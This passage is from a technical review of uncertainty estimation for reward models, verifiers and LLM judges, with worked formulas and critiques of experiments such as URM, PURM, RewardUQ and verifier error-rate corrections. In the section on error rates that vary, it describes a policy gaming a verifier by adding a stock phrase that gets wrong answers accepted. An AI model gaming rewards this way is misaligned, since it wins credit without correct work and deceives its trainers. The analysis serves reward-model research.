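Quality labels supply some of the missing information. Region flooding tuning (RgFT), an extension of OPRM, divides the ratings into bad (1 to 3), normal (4 to 6) and good (7 to 9), and trains the model to put its probability in the region that matches each response's label. In a simpler version, raising the rating of a preferred response labelled good from 7 to 9 did not reduce the loss. "Flooding" widens the set of rating combinations that count as correct, so that higher ratings for the preferred response and lower ratings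 for the other one reduce the loss again.

GPT-4o produced most of these labels. It scored each response on qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and the researchers mapped the average score to one of the three tiers. For mathematics and code, they also checked responses against known answers and moved incorrect ones to the bad tier. Six human experts labelled a separate set of role-play dialogues, and at least two of them had to agree on each label.

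The researchers measured calibration on responses from the original RewardBench, using ten bins. They grouped the ratings into the same three tiers and compared the model's probabilities with tier labels that GPT-4o and people had verified.

| Model, 32 billion parameters | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 without reward training | 69.6% | 26.7% | 96.3% |
| OPRM | 81.0% | 10.6% | 91.7% |
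| OPRM with RgFT | 90.9% | 5.2% | 96.1% |

The last column is the highest average confidence each model could have had, because ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy. If the models were overconfident in every bin, the untrained model and the best one were both about 96% confident on average, and ECE fell from 26.7% to 5.2% only because the best model was right more often. This is possible but unconfirmed, because the paper does not give average confidences.

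GPT-4o's role in both sets of labels is another reason for caution, because RgFT may have taught the model to match GPT-4o's standard as well as to judge the quality of the responses. RgFT lowered the model's accuracy on RewardBench pairs from 91.3% to 88.9%, but raised it from 66.1% to 67.3% on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of tasks with checkable answers.

### Quantile regression

A reward model can also predict percentiles of the reward. Nicolai Dorka proposed this in 2024 in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*. Quantile regression penalises an estimate $q$ of the $\tau$ quantile, given an observed rating $R$, by

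$$\rho_\tau(R, q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(R-q) & \text{if } R \ge q,\\ (1-\tau)(q-R) & \text{if } R < q. \end{cases}$$

With $\tau = 0.9$, the loss is 0.9 for an estimate that is 1 too low and 0.1 for one that is 1 too high. The average loss is therefore lowest when 90% of the ratings fall below the estimate.

Unlike a normal distribution, quantiles can follow any shape. If half of the annotators rate a response 1 and the other half rate it 5, the 10th percentile is 1 and the 90th is 5. A normal distribution fitted to the same ratings peaks at 3, a rating nobody gave. Dorka's model outperformed comparable single-score models on RewardBench. However, its quantiles describe how ratings vary, and the loss does not make them spread out on prompts unlike the training data. Researchers have also applied quantile heads to the steps of partial solutions.

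### A variance learned from ratings

The Uncertainty-aware Reward Model (URM) by Lou and colleagues outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. A weighted sum of the attribute scores then gives the reward. The training data are the ratings in HelpSteer2, where each response has a separate score for each attribute. One version of the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the rating $R$, which for each attribute is, up to a constant,

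$$\log s + \frac{(R-\mu)^2}{2s^2}.$$

If the model cannot distinguish two responses, one rated 2 and the other 4, the best values are $\mu = 3$ and $s = 1$. A smaller $s$ makes the second term too large, and a larger $s$ puts too much probability on ratings that never occur. Unlike comparisons, ratings therefore determine the spread directly. This spread includes any variation the model fails to explain, so it can reflect the model's limitations as well as noise in the ratings.

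A second version samples a score from the normal distribution and penalises its squared distance from the rating. The expected penalty is $(\mu - R)^2 + s^2$, which is always lowest at $s = 0$. Lou and colleagues derived this effect and observed it in training, where the standard deviations shrank to around 0.01. They suggest that the remaining spread shows how familiar the model is with an input, but it no longer estimates how much ratings vary.

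On RewardBench, with two existing reward models as starting points, the sampling version was the most accurate, but the likelihood version represented uncertainty better.

| Model | Starting from Fsfairx | Starting from Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 84.4 | 92.5 |
| Trained on HelpSteer2, single score | 88.3 | 92.0 |
| URM, likelihood loss | 87.6 | 91.7 |
| URM, sampling loss | 89.9 | 92.9 |

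Most of the gain over Fsfairx came from the additional training data, since a single-score model reached 88.3. The distribution may not account for all of the remaining 1.6 points, because the researchers built the sampling version by averaging the weights of two trained models. The likelihood version, which they used in their other uncertainty experiments, scored slightly lower than the single-score model from both starting points, so its value depends on whether its uncertainty estimates are useful. In one reinforcement-learning experiment, a policy trained on URM's rewards beat its starting model 60.2% of the time, and more often when the researchers penalised uncertain rewards.

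### A variance learned from comparisons

Ratings are less common than comparisons, so Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, try to learn the variance from comparisons alone. Their model, PURM, adds a second output to a standard reward model, so that each response gets a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The Bradley-Terry probability then becomes an average over possible margins:

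$$P(1 \succ 2) = \int \sigma(z)\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(z;\ \mu_1-\mu_2,\ s_1^2+s_2^2\right)dz.$$

This integral has no simple formula, so PURM estimates it by sampling margins. Training maximises the probability of the recorded preferences.

Sun and colleagues explain why the spread should grow on difficult pairs. If the model ranks a pair correctly, a wider spread lowers the probability of the recorded label, so training narrows the spread. If the ranking is wrong, a wider spread moves the probability towards 0.5 and reduces the loss. When the margin is 2 in the wrong direction, raising its standard deviation from 0 to 3 lowers the loss from 2.13 to about 1.27.

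A smaller margin also moves the preference probability towards 0.5, so it can be hard to tell from a wider spread. In the earlier example of point estimates, a mean margin of 2 with a standard deviation of 3 gave a probability of about 0.72, the same as a margin of 0.94 with no uncertainty. If the first response wins about 72% of such comparisons, both descriptions fit equally well. Comparing one response with many others would help, because a wide spread moves its probability of winning towards 0.5 whether the other response is weak or strong. With only one comparison per response, how well the model separates mean from spread depends largely on how the network generalises.

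The code in the paper's appendix also differs from the stated objective, which averages the probability over the sampled margins and then takes the logarithm. The code takes the logarithm for each sample and then averages. Because $-\log\sigma(z)$ is convex, the code's loss increases with the spread for every pair, whether or not the model ranks it correctly. In the example with a margin of 2 in the wrong direction, the loss rises from 2.13 to about 2.62. If the experiments used this code, training always narrowed the spread, as in URM's sampling version, and the explanation for wrongly ranked pairs does not apply.

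PURM was slightly more accurate than a standard reward model on RewardBench and about as accurate as an ensemble of five. All these models started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives accuracy first and log loss second.

| Category | Bradley-Terry | Five Bradley-Terry models | PURM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.0%, 0.180 | 95.5%, 0.168 | 96.1%, 0.151 |
| Chat Hard | 48.8%, 1.040 | 50.7%, 1.028 | 50.2%, 1.020 |
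| Safety | 75.3%, 0.519 | 78.5%, 0.473 | 76.8%, 0.507 |
| Reasoning | 93.8%, 0.383 | 96.4%, 0.358 | 96.2%, 0.354 |

PURM's extra output did not stop it from giving confident probabilities on Chat Hard pairs, even though it ranked only about half of them correctly, no better than chance. Its log loss was 1.02, compared with 0.69 for predicting 0.5 on every pair.

Sun and colleagues do not use the standard deviation itself as the measure of uncertainty. They argue that a spread of 10 means little if scores differ by thousands. Their measure is the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of many other prompts and responses, calculated with the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

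$$\text{BC} = \sqrt{\frac{2 s_1 s_2}{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\ \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(s_1^2+s_2^2)}\right).$$

The overlap between two distributions depends on their means as well as their spreads. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the overlap is 0.88 when their means differ by 1 and 0.14 when they differ by 4. This dependence on the means causes two problems. Per-prompt offsets, which Bradley-Terry training leaves undetermined, change the overlap. And a response that scores 10 when all the others score about 0 has almost no overlap with them, so it counts as highly certain, even if its score is high only because of a flaw in the reward model.

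The dependence on means also complicates PURM's main test of aleatoric uncertainty. As the researchers reversed more of the training labels, the average overlap rose until half were reversed and then fell, as a good measure of label noise should. But contradictory labels also bring the mean scores closer together, which increases the overlap even if the standard deviations don't change.

The test of epistemic uncertainty used data from outside the training domains. The average overlap was 0.031 on familiar chat data, 0.050 and 0.058 on two mathematics datasets, 0.058 on legal questions, 0.046 on Chinese text and 0.065 on Japanese text. PURM's uncertainty responds to a change of domain, but the experiment did not measure whether its rankings were less accurate where the overlap was higher.

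A separate validation model scored policies during training. Scores peaked at around 1,500 steps for a policy trained with a standard reward model and at around 3,000 steps for one trained with PURM and an uncertainty penalty. Without the penalty, PURM did only slightly better than the standard model. The validation model was trained on the other half of the same preference data, so it may share some of PURM's errors.

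### Ensembles of heads and adapters

A variance head usually learns to estimate noise from training examples, but there are no such examples for an unfamiliar prompt. An ensemble instead uses several trained scorers and measures how much their scores differ. Training makes the scorers agree on familiar responses, but their scores can differ on unfamiliar ones because each scorer generalises in its own way.

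Training several complete language models is expensive, so most ensembles share one. *RewardUQ* tests two cheaper designs. The first takes the final features of a language model, keeps the model fixed and trains 20 small networks, called heads, to turn these features into scores. The second trains eight sets of low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small matrices added throughout the language model, so each member can also change the features. In both, the reward is the mean of the $K$ members' scores and the uncertainty is their standard deviation:

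$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2}.$$

Each member of the ensemble minimises the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty on the distance between its weights and their random starting values. The penalty keeps the ensemble diverse because weights that the data barely constrain stay near their starting values, which differ between members. The members therefore disagree on unfamiliar responses.

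Lou and colleagues combine three complete URMs, trained with different random seeds, into an ensemble called URME. It measures epistemic uncertainty as the largest difference between any two members' rewards, so rewards of 2.0, 2.1 and 3.5 give a value of 1.5. URME can also use the largest variance that any member reports, which is meant to capture both kinds of uncertainty.

### Why ensemble scores need centring

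Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix the zero point of a score, so members of an ensemble can produce different scores but identical preferences. Suppose one member scores two responses at 3 and 2, and another scores them at 13 and 12. Both margins are 1, so both members give the first response a 0.73 probability of being preferred. Across the two members, each response's score has a standard deviation of 7.07, but the margin has a standard deviation of zero.

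If a developer builds intervals of two standard deviations around the mean scores, the first response gets $8 \pm 14.1$ and the second $7 \pm 14.1$. The possible margins run from about −27 to 29, and the preference probability from almost 0 to almost 1. The ensemble therefore appears completely uncertain about which response is better, even though its members agree exactly on this pair.

*RewardUQ* addresses this with an extra term in each member's loss:

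$$\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum \big(r_k(x,y^+)+r_k(x,y^-)\big)^2.$$

The pair (3, 2) contributes 25 and the pair (13, 12) contributes 625, before multiplication by $\gamma$ and averaging. The term is zero when both members score the responses at 0.5 and −0.5. This keeps the margin at 1 and removes the false disagreement. The paper notes that many implementations overlook this step, but the best settings found in its own search left the term off for three of the ten base models. Shared features and similar starting values may therefore sometimes keep the members close enough without it.

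Centring moves the average score of every training pair towards zero, whether both responses are excellent or both are terrible, so scores become even less useful for comparing different prompts. It also acts only on training pairs and may not align the members on new prompts. The alternative is to calculate each member's margin first and then take the standard deviation of those margins. When a system samples several responses to one prompt, it can achieve the same effect by subtracting each member's average score for that prompt from that member's scores. URME largely avoids the problem because its members learn from ratings on a fixed scale.

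### Dropout and the Bayesian linear head

Dropout sets some of a network's features to zero at random at each training step, which discourages the network from relying too much on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. If they leave it on, repeated passes over the same response give different scores, and their standard deviation serves as the uncertainty estimate.

The version in *RewardUQ* trains no separate reward model. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy $\pi_\theta$ on comparisons and defines an implicit reward,

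$$r(x,y) = c(x) + \lambda\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\lambda$ a constant and $c(x)$ a per-prompt offset that cancels in comparisons. The method samples 20 dropout masks before the network's final layer. This is cheap, but the size of the spread depends partly on the dropout rate, for which the researchers tried values from 1% to 10%. The log-probability of a response is also a sum over its tokens, so a long answer could get a larger spread just because it is long.

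The Bayesian linear head replaces sampling with a formula. A fixed language model turns each prompt and response into a vector of features $z$, and the reward is $\theta^\top z$, with one weight per feature. The method starts from a normal distribution over the weights, centred on zero, and uses the comparisons to update it. A Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the most probable weights, gives

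$$H = \sum w\,(z^+-z^-)(z^+-z^-)^\top + \lambda I, \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}.$$

$H$ measures how much information the comparisons give about each direction in feature space. $\lambda$ is the strength of the initial distribution, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $w = \sigma'(m)$ is the slope of the logistic function at the pair's margin $m$.

For example, suppose there are two features, $\lambda$ is 1, and the dataset has 99 pairs whose responses differ by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second. If $w$ is 1 for every pair, $H$ is diag(100, 1). A response with features (1, 0) then has an uncertainty of $\sqrt{1/100} = 0.1$, while a response with features (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1 because the dataset has no information about the second feature's effect on reward.

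*RewardUQ* simplifies by setting every $w$ to 1, because the true values change whenever the model does. The true value of each $w$ is at most 0.25. If all 99 pairs had a margin of 0, the uncertainty along the first direction would be 0.20 instead of 0.10. With margins of 4 it would be 0.60, because predictable comparisons provide little information about the model's weights. Multiplying every uncertainty by one constant can correct the overall scale, but not the difference between easy and difficult pairs.

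The Bayesian head also has a version of the centring problem. If two responses have features (1, 3) and (0, 3), where the second feature describes the topic of the prompt, each score has an uncertainty of about 3. The topic cancels in the margin, so the margin's uncertainty is only 0.1. The formula also takes the features as given, so if the language model gives an unfamiliar program nearly the same features as familiar code, the uncertainty will be small, however inaccurate the score is.

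### Comparing the epistemic methods

*RewardUQ* compares the ensemble of heads, the ensemble of adapters, dropout and the Bayesian head. It assumes that each response has one true reward and attributes all noise in the labels to the Bradley-Terry model, so any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. The training data were UltraFeedback (62,000 pairs), a Skywork dataset (77,000) and the preference data for Tulu 3 (273,000). The base models were general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. *RewardUQ* tested the adapters and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because these methods need more compute.

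The framework puts an interval of $r \pm \beta u$ around each score and calls a prediction confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. With $\beta = 2$, scores of 2 and 0 give a confident prediction if both uncertainties are 0.4, but not if both are 0.6. The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs that the model ranks correctly and confidently, and the confident-false rate is the share that it ranks incorrectly but confidently.

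The researchers combine these rates into a ranking score. If $T$ and $F$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and $CT$ and $CF$ are the numbers of these that are confident, the score is

$$\frac{CT}{T+0.2F} - \frac{CF}{F+0.2T}.$$

This score can favour models that report too little uncertainty. Take three models that each rank 100 of 110 pairs correctly.

| Model | Confident and correct | Confident and incorrect | Ranking score |
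|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Bolder | 70 | 5 | 0.52 |
| No uncertainty at all | 100 | 10 | 0.65 |

The model with no uncertainty ranks first, although all ten of its errors are confident. To guard against this when choosing each method's settings, the researchers first discard those with poor calibration on validation data. They also introduce a calibration error for the bounds, which counts only cases where the observed frequency falls outside the predicted range. Very wide intervals have no error by this measure, so it too must be used with a second measure.

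The Bayesian head had the best ranking score in most settings, but it fell behind the ensemble of heads when the training data were UltraFeedback. The size of the base model and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. Methods with fixed features did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model, which had already been trained on about 26 million comparisons. When the starting point was a general Qwen3 model, adapters and dropout did better than the fixed-feature methods because they could change the features.

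Larger models brought diminishing returns. Their confident-true rate rose faster than their confident-false rate fell, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. ECE was typically below 0.10 for all four methods. The error of the bounds was typically below 0.04 but rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the general 32-billion-parameter model.

The low ECE was measured on probabilities from the average scores, so it does not show that the uncertainty estimates are good. The confident-true and confident-false rates don't isolate the quality of those estimates either. A prediction counts as confident when the two responses' intervals don't overlap, which happens when the margin exceeds $\beta(u_1+u_2)$. If $u$ were the same for every response, this would be a fixed threshold on the margin, and confident predictions would still be right more often, because predictions with large margins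 usually are. *RewardUQ* also did not train any policies against these reward models, so its rankings don't show which method would work best in training.

### Whether disagreement predicts error

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving trained ensembles whose members started from the same language model but had different final layers and were trained on different random samples of the data. The averaged predictions were well calibrated, but the members' disagreement correlated only weakly with the model's errors. Using this disagreement to choose new pairs to label worked no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model.

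If the underlying language model represents length much more clearly than correctness, all 20 heads may learn to prefer long answers. They would then give a long, wrong answer a high score with very little disagreement. Adding heads would make the estimate of disagreement more precise but would not reveal the shared flaw.

Of these later experiments, those by Lou and colleagues give the best evidence that uncertainty can indicate errors. On 2,000 held-out prompts, both URM and URME ranked responses more accurately when the researchers removed high-uncertainty cases. URME's members also disagreed more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, but this was an easy test. The unfamiliar examples in the appendix are multiplication problems answered with bare numbers, which look nothing like the training conversations.

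These results do not overturn the earlier finding. URME's three members all start from the same reward model, and its experiment does not compare the ensemble's uncertainty with the margin, which any reward model already provides. The adapters in *RewardUQ* let members differ more than separate final layers do, but the members still share one pretrained model, and the paper does not report how strongly their disagreement correlates with error. A direct test would take pairs with the same average margin and check whether the ensemble ranks more of them incorrectly when its members disagree about the margin.

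## Attaching confidence to verifiers and judges

Ensembles and variance heads estimate the uncertainty in a score, but many verifiers output only a pass or a fail. Training usually turns a pass into a reward of 1, as if the answer were certainly correct. The actual chance that it is correct depends on how often the verifier makes mistakes and what share of the answers it checks are correct.

### What a pass means in different domains

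A verifier's false-positive rate, $\rho_0$, is the share of wrong answers that it passes. Its false-negative rate, $\rho_1$, is the share of correct answers that it fails. If a fraction $\pi$ of all answers are correct, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{(1-\rho_1)\,\pi}{(1-\rho_1)\,\pi + \rho_0\,(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose a verifier has a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2. In a hard domain where 200 of 1,000 answers are correct, it passes 160 correct answers and 80 wrong ones, so 67% of its passes are correct. In an easy domain where 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, it passes 640 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, so 97% of its passes are correct.

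| Share of all answers that are correct | Correct among passes | Correct among fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 5% |
| 80% | 97% | 47% |

In the easy domain, nearly half of the rejected answers are correct, although the verifier's error rates are the same as in the hard domain.

These shares are easy to confuse with error rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that over 38% of the responses a rule-based checker rejected in a mathematics dataset were correct, but presents it as a false-negative rate, which would be the share of correct responses that were rejected. If the checker never passes a wrong answer and 38% of its rejections are correct, the false-negative rate is about 15% when 80% of all answers are correct, and about 61% when half are.

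False positives are more common when the verifier is a language model. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which such verifiers passed 35% to 67% of wrong answers that opened with a phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step".

### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows both error rates can make the reward right on average. Let $R^*$ be the true reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\tilde R$ be the verifier's verdict. The average verdict is $(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)R^* + \rho_0$, so solving for $R^*$ gives the corrected reward

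$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - \rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}.$$

If a verifier passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of correct ones, the corrected reward is 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a fail. The average reward is then $0.8 \times 1.29 - 0.2 \times 0.14 \approx 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Unlike Bayes' rule, this formula can be used without knowing what share of answers is correct. In the example, the verifier passes 24% of all answers in the hard domain and 66% in the easy one, and the formula turns these into the true accuracies of 20% and 80%. It does not make any single verdict more reliable, and the 1.29 it assigns to a pass is not a probability. The formula also makes the reward noisier. With error rates of 0.3 and 0.4, a pass becomes 2.33 and a fail becomes −1.

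Cai and colleagues call this the backward correction. They also propose a forward correction, which needs only the false-negative rate $\rho_1$. This correction multiplies each response's contribution to the gradient by $\rho_1$ after a pass and by $\rho_1 - 1$ after a fail, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. Correct answers then have no effect on average, while wrong answers become less likely. Cai and colleagues prove that the average update points in the same direction as it would with perfect rewards.

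Under the same assumptions, however, the uncorrected verdicts also have this property, because the forward weights are the verdict minus 0.8, and subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average gradient. Errors that depend only on whether an answer is correct therefore slow training, here to 70% of its normal speed, and make it noisier, but don't send it in the wrong direction.

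GRPO's normalisation would cancel both corrections because it cancels any linear change to the reward. Cai and colleagues therefore leave out the normalisation and pass the corrected values directly to the optimiser. If one of eight responses passes, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65 and the others −0.38, while the forward correction gives 0.2 and −0.8. If all eight fail, the prompt provides no training signal under GRPO, but the forward correction makes all eight responses less likely.

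### What the corrections gained

Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by rechecking some of the failed responses. A rule-based checker grades every response, and a random 10% of those it fails go to TinyV, a verifier model with 1.5 billion parameters. Suppose the checker passes 400 of 1,000 responses, and TinyV overturns 6 of the 60 failures it rechecks. That implies about 60 wrongly failed responses and a false-negative rate of $60/460 = 0.13$. The estimate assumes that the checker never passes a wrong answer and that TinyV is always right. If TinyV also passed 10% of the wrong answers it rechecked, the estimate would rise to 0.22.

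They trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks, including two years of the AIME competition. With artificial errors at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, both corrections did nearly as well as training with perfect rewards. The table shows average accuracy when the errors came from the real checker.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based reward | TinyV as reward | Appeals only | Appeals and forward correction |
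|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction beat the plain rule-based reward by 1.4 to 2.4 points on all four models. With eight attempts per problem, it was ahead on only two.

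It is unclear whether these gains come from correcting the verifier's errors. Appeals alone, which restore the reward when TinyV overturns a rejection, did worse than the plain rules on three of the four models. The corrected runs also omit GRPO's normalisation, and no reported baseline omits it without applying a correction. In the experiments with artificial errors, the forward method did about as well with assumed false-negative rates between 0.1 and 0.3 as with the true rate of 0.2. The researchers interpret this as robustness, but we would also expect it if most of the benefit came from dropping the normalisation.

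A side result supports this. Training Llama on uncorrected noisy rewards cut its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 74% to 44%, while perfect rewards and both corrections left it at about 74%. Errors that only slow training down shouldn't cause such a large drop, so part of it probably comes from steps the theory leaves out, such as normalisation.

### Error rates that vary

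When error rates differ between domains but not within them, they change how much each domain influences training. With error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 in mathematics, a correct answer's average verdict is 0.7 higher than a wrong answer's. With rates of 0.3 and 0.3 in law, the difference is 0.4. Without normalisation, mathematics has 1.75 times as much influence per prompt as law. Correcting each domain separately would make the two differences equal, but a single correction with pooled rates divides both by the same number, so the imbalance remains.

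Error rates that depend on the answer are a more serious problem, because the policy can learn to exploit them. Suppose a stock opening phrase raises the chance that a wrong answer passes from 0.1 to 0.6. A correction that assumes a rate of 0.1 then gives a wrong answer with the phrase an average reward of 0.71 instead of 0, so the policy can earn most of the reward for a correct answer by adding the phrase. Cai and colleagues show that the remaining bias is a covariance that measures how much the verdicts on equally correct responses vary with features the policy can change. Where this is large, they recommend strengthening the verifier or modelling its reliability for each response.

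They also tested errors that depend on format. Every wrong answer had a 20% chance of passing, while correct answers failed 5% of the time in a standard format and 45% of the time in a risky one, such as a decimal. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%.

This is encouraging, but the errors in this test were fairly harmless. With average error rates of 0.2 and 0.25, the backward correction gives a correct answer an average reward of 1.36 in the standard format and 0.64 in the risky one. The policy can respond by writing its answers in the standard format, which does no harm. If a phrase got wrong answers accepted, the policy could respond by adding that phrase to wrong answers, which would be harmful.

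### Soft verdicts from learned verifiers

A learned verifier can attach a probability to each verdict, so a developer doesn't have to rely on one error rate for a whole domain. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this on questions that rules often can't grade. By their count, only 60.3% of mathematics problems and 45.4% of questions from a wider range of subjects have a single numerical answer that a rule can check.

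Their verifier reads the question, a reference answer and the last step of the response, then outputs 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch. The binary reward is this verdict, and the soft reward is the probability that the verifier assigns to a match. If that probability is 0.6, a sampled verdict is 1 six times out of ten on average, so both rewards average 0.6. The soft reward helps mainly by removing the randomness of sampling a verdict.

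The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics and, separately, on college exam questions from at least 48 subjects, using 30,000 examples each time. They compared rule-based rewards with verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and from RM-7B, a smaller verifier trained on 160,000 of the larger model's verdicts. The table averages accuracy over the three training algorithms.

| Source of reward | Mathematics, binary | Mathematics, soft | Many subjects, binary | Many subjects, soft |
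|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 57.4% | 44.2% | 25.2% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 62.0% | 62.0% | 28.4% | 29.9% |
| RM-7B | 62.5% | 62.1% | 28.2% | 30.1% |

The soft rule-based reward did badly because it measures word overlap with the reference answer rather than confidence. If the reference is "42", the response "The answer is 42" gets 0.25 because only one of its four words matches.

Soft rewards from learned verifiers made almost no difference in mathematics. Su and colleagues suggest that the verifier is nearly certain because matching two mathematical answers is easy. On the wider range of subjects, the gain from soft rewards with RM-7B depended on the training algorithm. Scores rose by 3.9 points with REINFORCE and 1.9 with RLOO, but fell by 0.1 with REINFORCE++. With REINFORCE, accuracy rose from 28.4% to 35.6% in the humanities and from 29.0% to 32.7% in science and engineering.

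Replacing rules with a learned verifier helped more consistently than making the verifier's verdicts soft. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 examples, accuracy on the wider range of subjects fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with rules but rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the learned verifier, RM-7B. Both runs used binary rewards, so this result is not evidence for soft ones.

Su and colleagues did not measure whether the verifier's probabilities match observed frequencies. RM-7B learned from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, so its probabilities at best estimate how often that model would accept an answer. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also graded the final tests. Its grades agreed closely with GPT-4o's, which makes a serious bias less likely, although the two models could share some errors.

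### Four ways to measure a judge's confidence

An LLM judge often has no reference answer to compare with, so researchers have to estimate its confidence from the judge itself. They use four main methods.

| Method | Source of the probability | Calls per judgment | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A number that the judge writes next to its verdict | 1 | Only the judge's text |
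| Agreement | The share of repeated samples with the most common verdict | Usually 10 | Only the judge's text |
| Token probabilities | The probability of the token that names the verdict | 1 | Access to the token probabilities |
| Linear probe | A weighted sum of the judge's internal activations | 1 | Access to the activations, and labelled verdicts |

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the other way round. A calibration result for one method of measuring confidence therefore doesn't carry over to another.

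*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares the three methods that don't need a probe. The researchers tested 14 judges on 350 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, a benchmark of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding questions. In each pair, one response is correct and the other is subtly wrong. The table shows six of the judges, with accuracy taken from the stated-confidence test.

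| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, agreement over 10 samples | ECE, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9% | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0% | 34.5% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4% | 34.9% | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3% | 47.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0% | 47.4% | 54.3% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.9% | 57.0% | 67.4% | 66.1% |

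Stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement for 9 of the 14 judges, even though agreement needs ten times as many calls. But stated confidence was still poor, and only DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B had a better Brier score than they would get if the judge's overall accuracy were always given as the probability. It did carry some information, since GPT-4.1 was right on 83% of the pairs where its confidence was in the top or bottom tenth of the scale, compared with 63% overall.

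Agreement and token probabilities gave similar errors for most judges, probably because the prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation. Under that prompt, a judge that doesn't reason first picks its verdict in a single step, so drawing ten samples only estimates one token's probability, using more compute. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it answers, and different samples can follow different reasoning. Its majority verdict over ten samples was right 85.4% of the time, versus 76.9% for the single call.

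The study may exaggerate the judges' overconfidence. Guessing between two responses should be right half the time, but GPT-4.1-nano scored 27% and Mistral-Nemo 20%. This could happen if a judge got credit only for choosing correctly in both orders of the pair, though the paper's description of its experiment doesn't mention such a rule. The study would then be comparing a judge's confidence in one choice with its success at getting two right, which is harder.

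Tian and colleagues also gave the judges' verdicts, confidence scores and explanations to another language model, the fuser, which made the final decision. With Qwen3-235B as the fuser, accuracy reached 86.3% and ECE 6.4%, compared with 80.0% and 10.8% for a majority vote. Other fusers did much worse, and GPT-4o reached only 49.7% accuracy with an ECE of 44.1%. The best fuser was less than one percentage point more accurate than ten samples from DeepSeek-R1 alone, a difference of three pairs.

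### Linear probes on hidden states

At each layer, a language model represents its input as lists of numbers, known as activations or hidden states. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) take these numbers from a middle layer at the last token of the judgment and train a linear model on them to predict whether the verdict is right. Training minimises the Brier score and leaves the judge unchanged.

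They trained the probes on about 23,000 response pairs from the PPE dataset, which covers both human preferences and correctness. The judges were six standard models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. All eight judges reasoned and described their uncertainty in words before giving a verdict. The table gives the average ECE over the six standard judges.

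| Test data | Stated confidence | Majority share of 10 samples | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 0.134 | 0.165 | 0.042 |
| PPE Preference | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.066 |
| JudgeBench | 0.162 | 0.190 | 0.085 |
| RewardBench | 0.040 | 0.082 | 0.129 |

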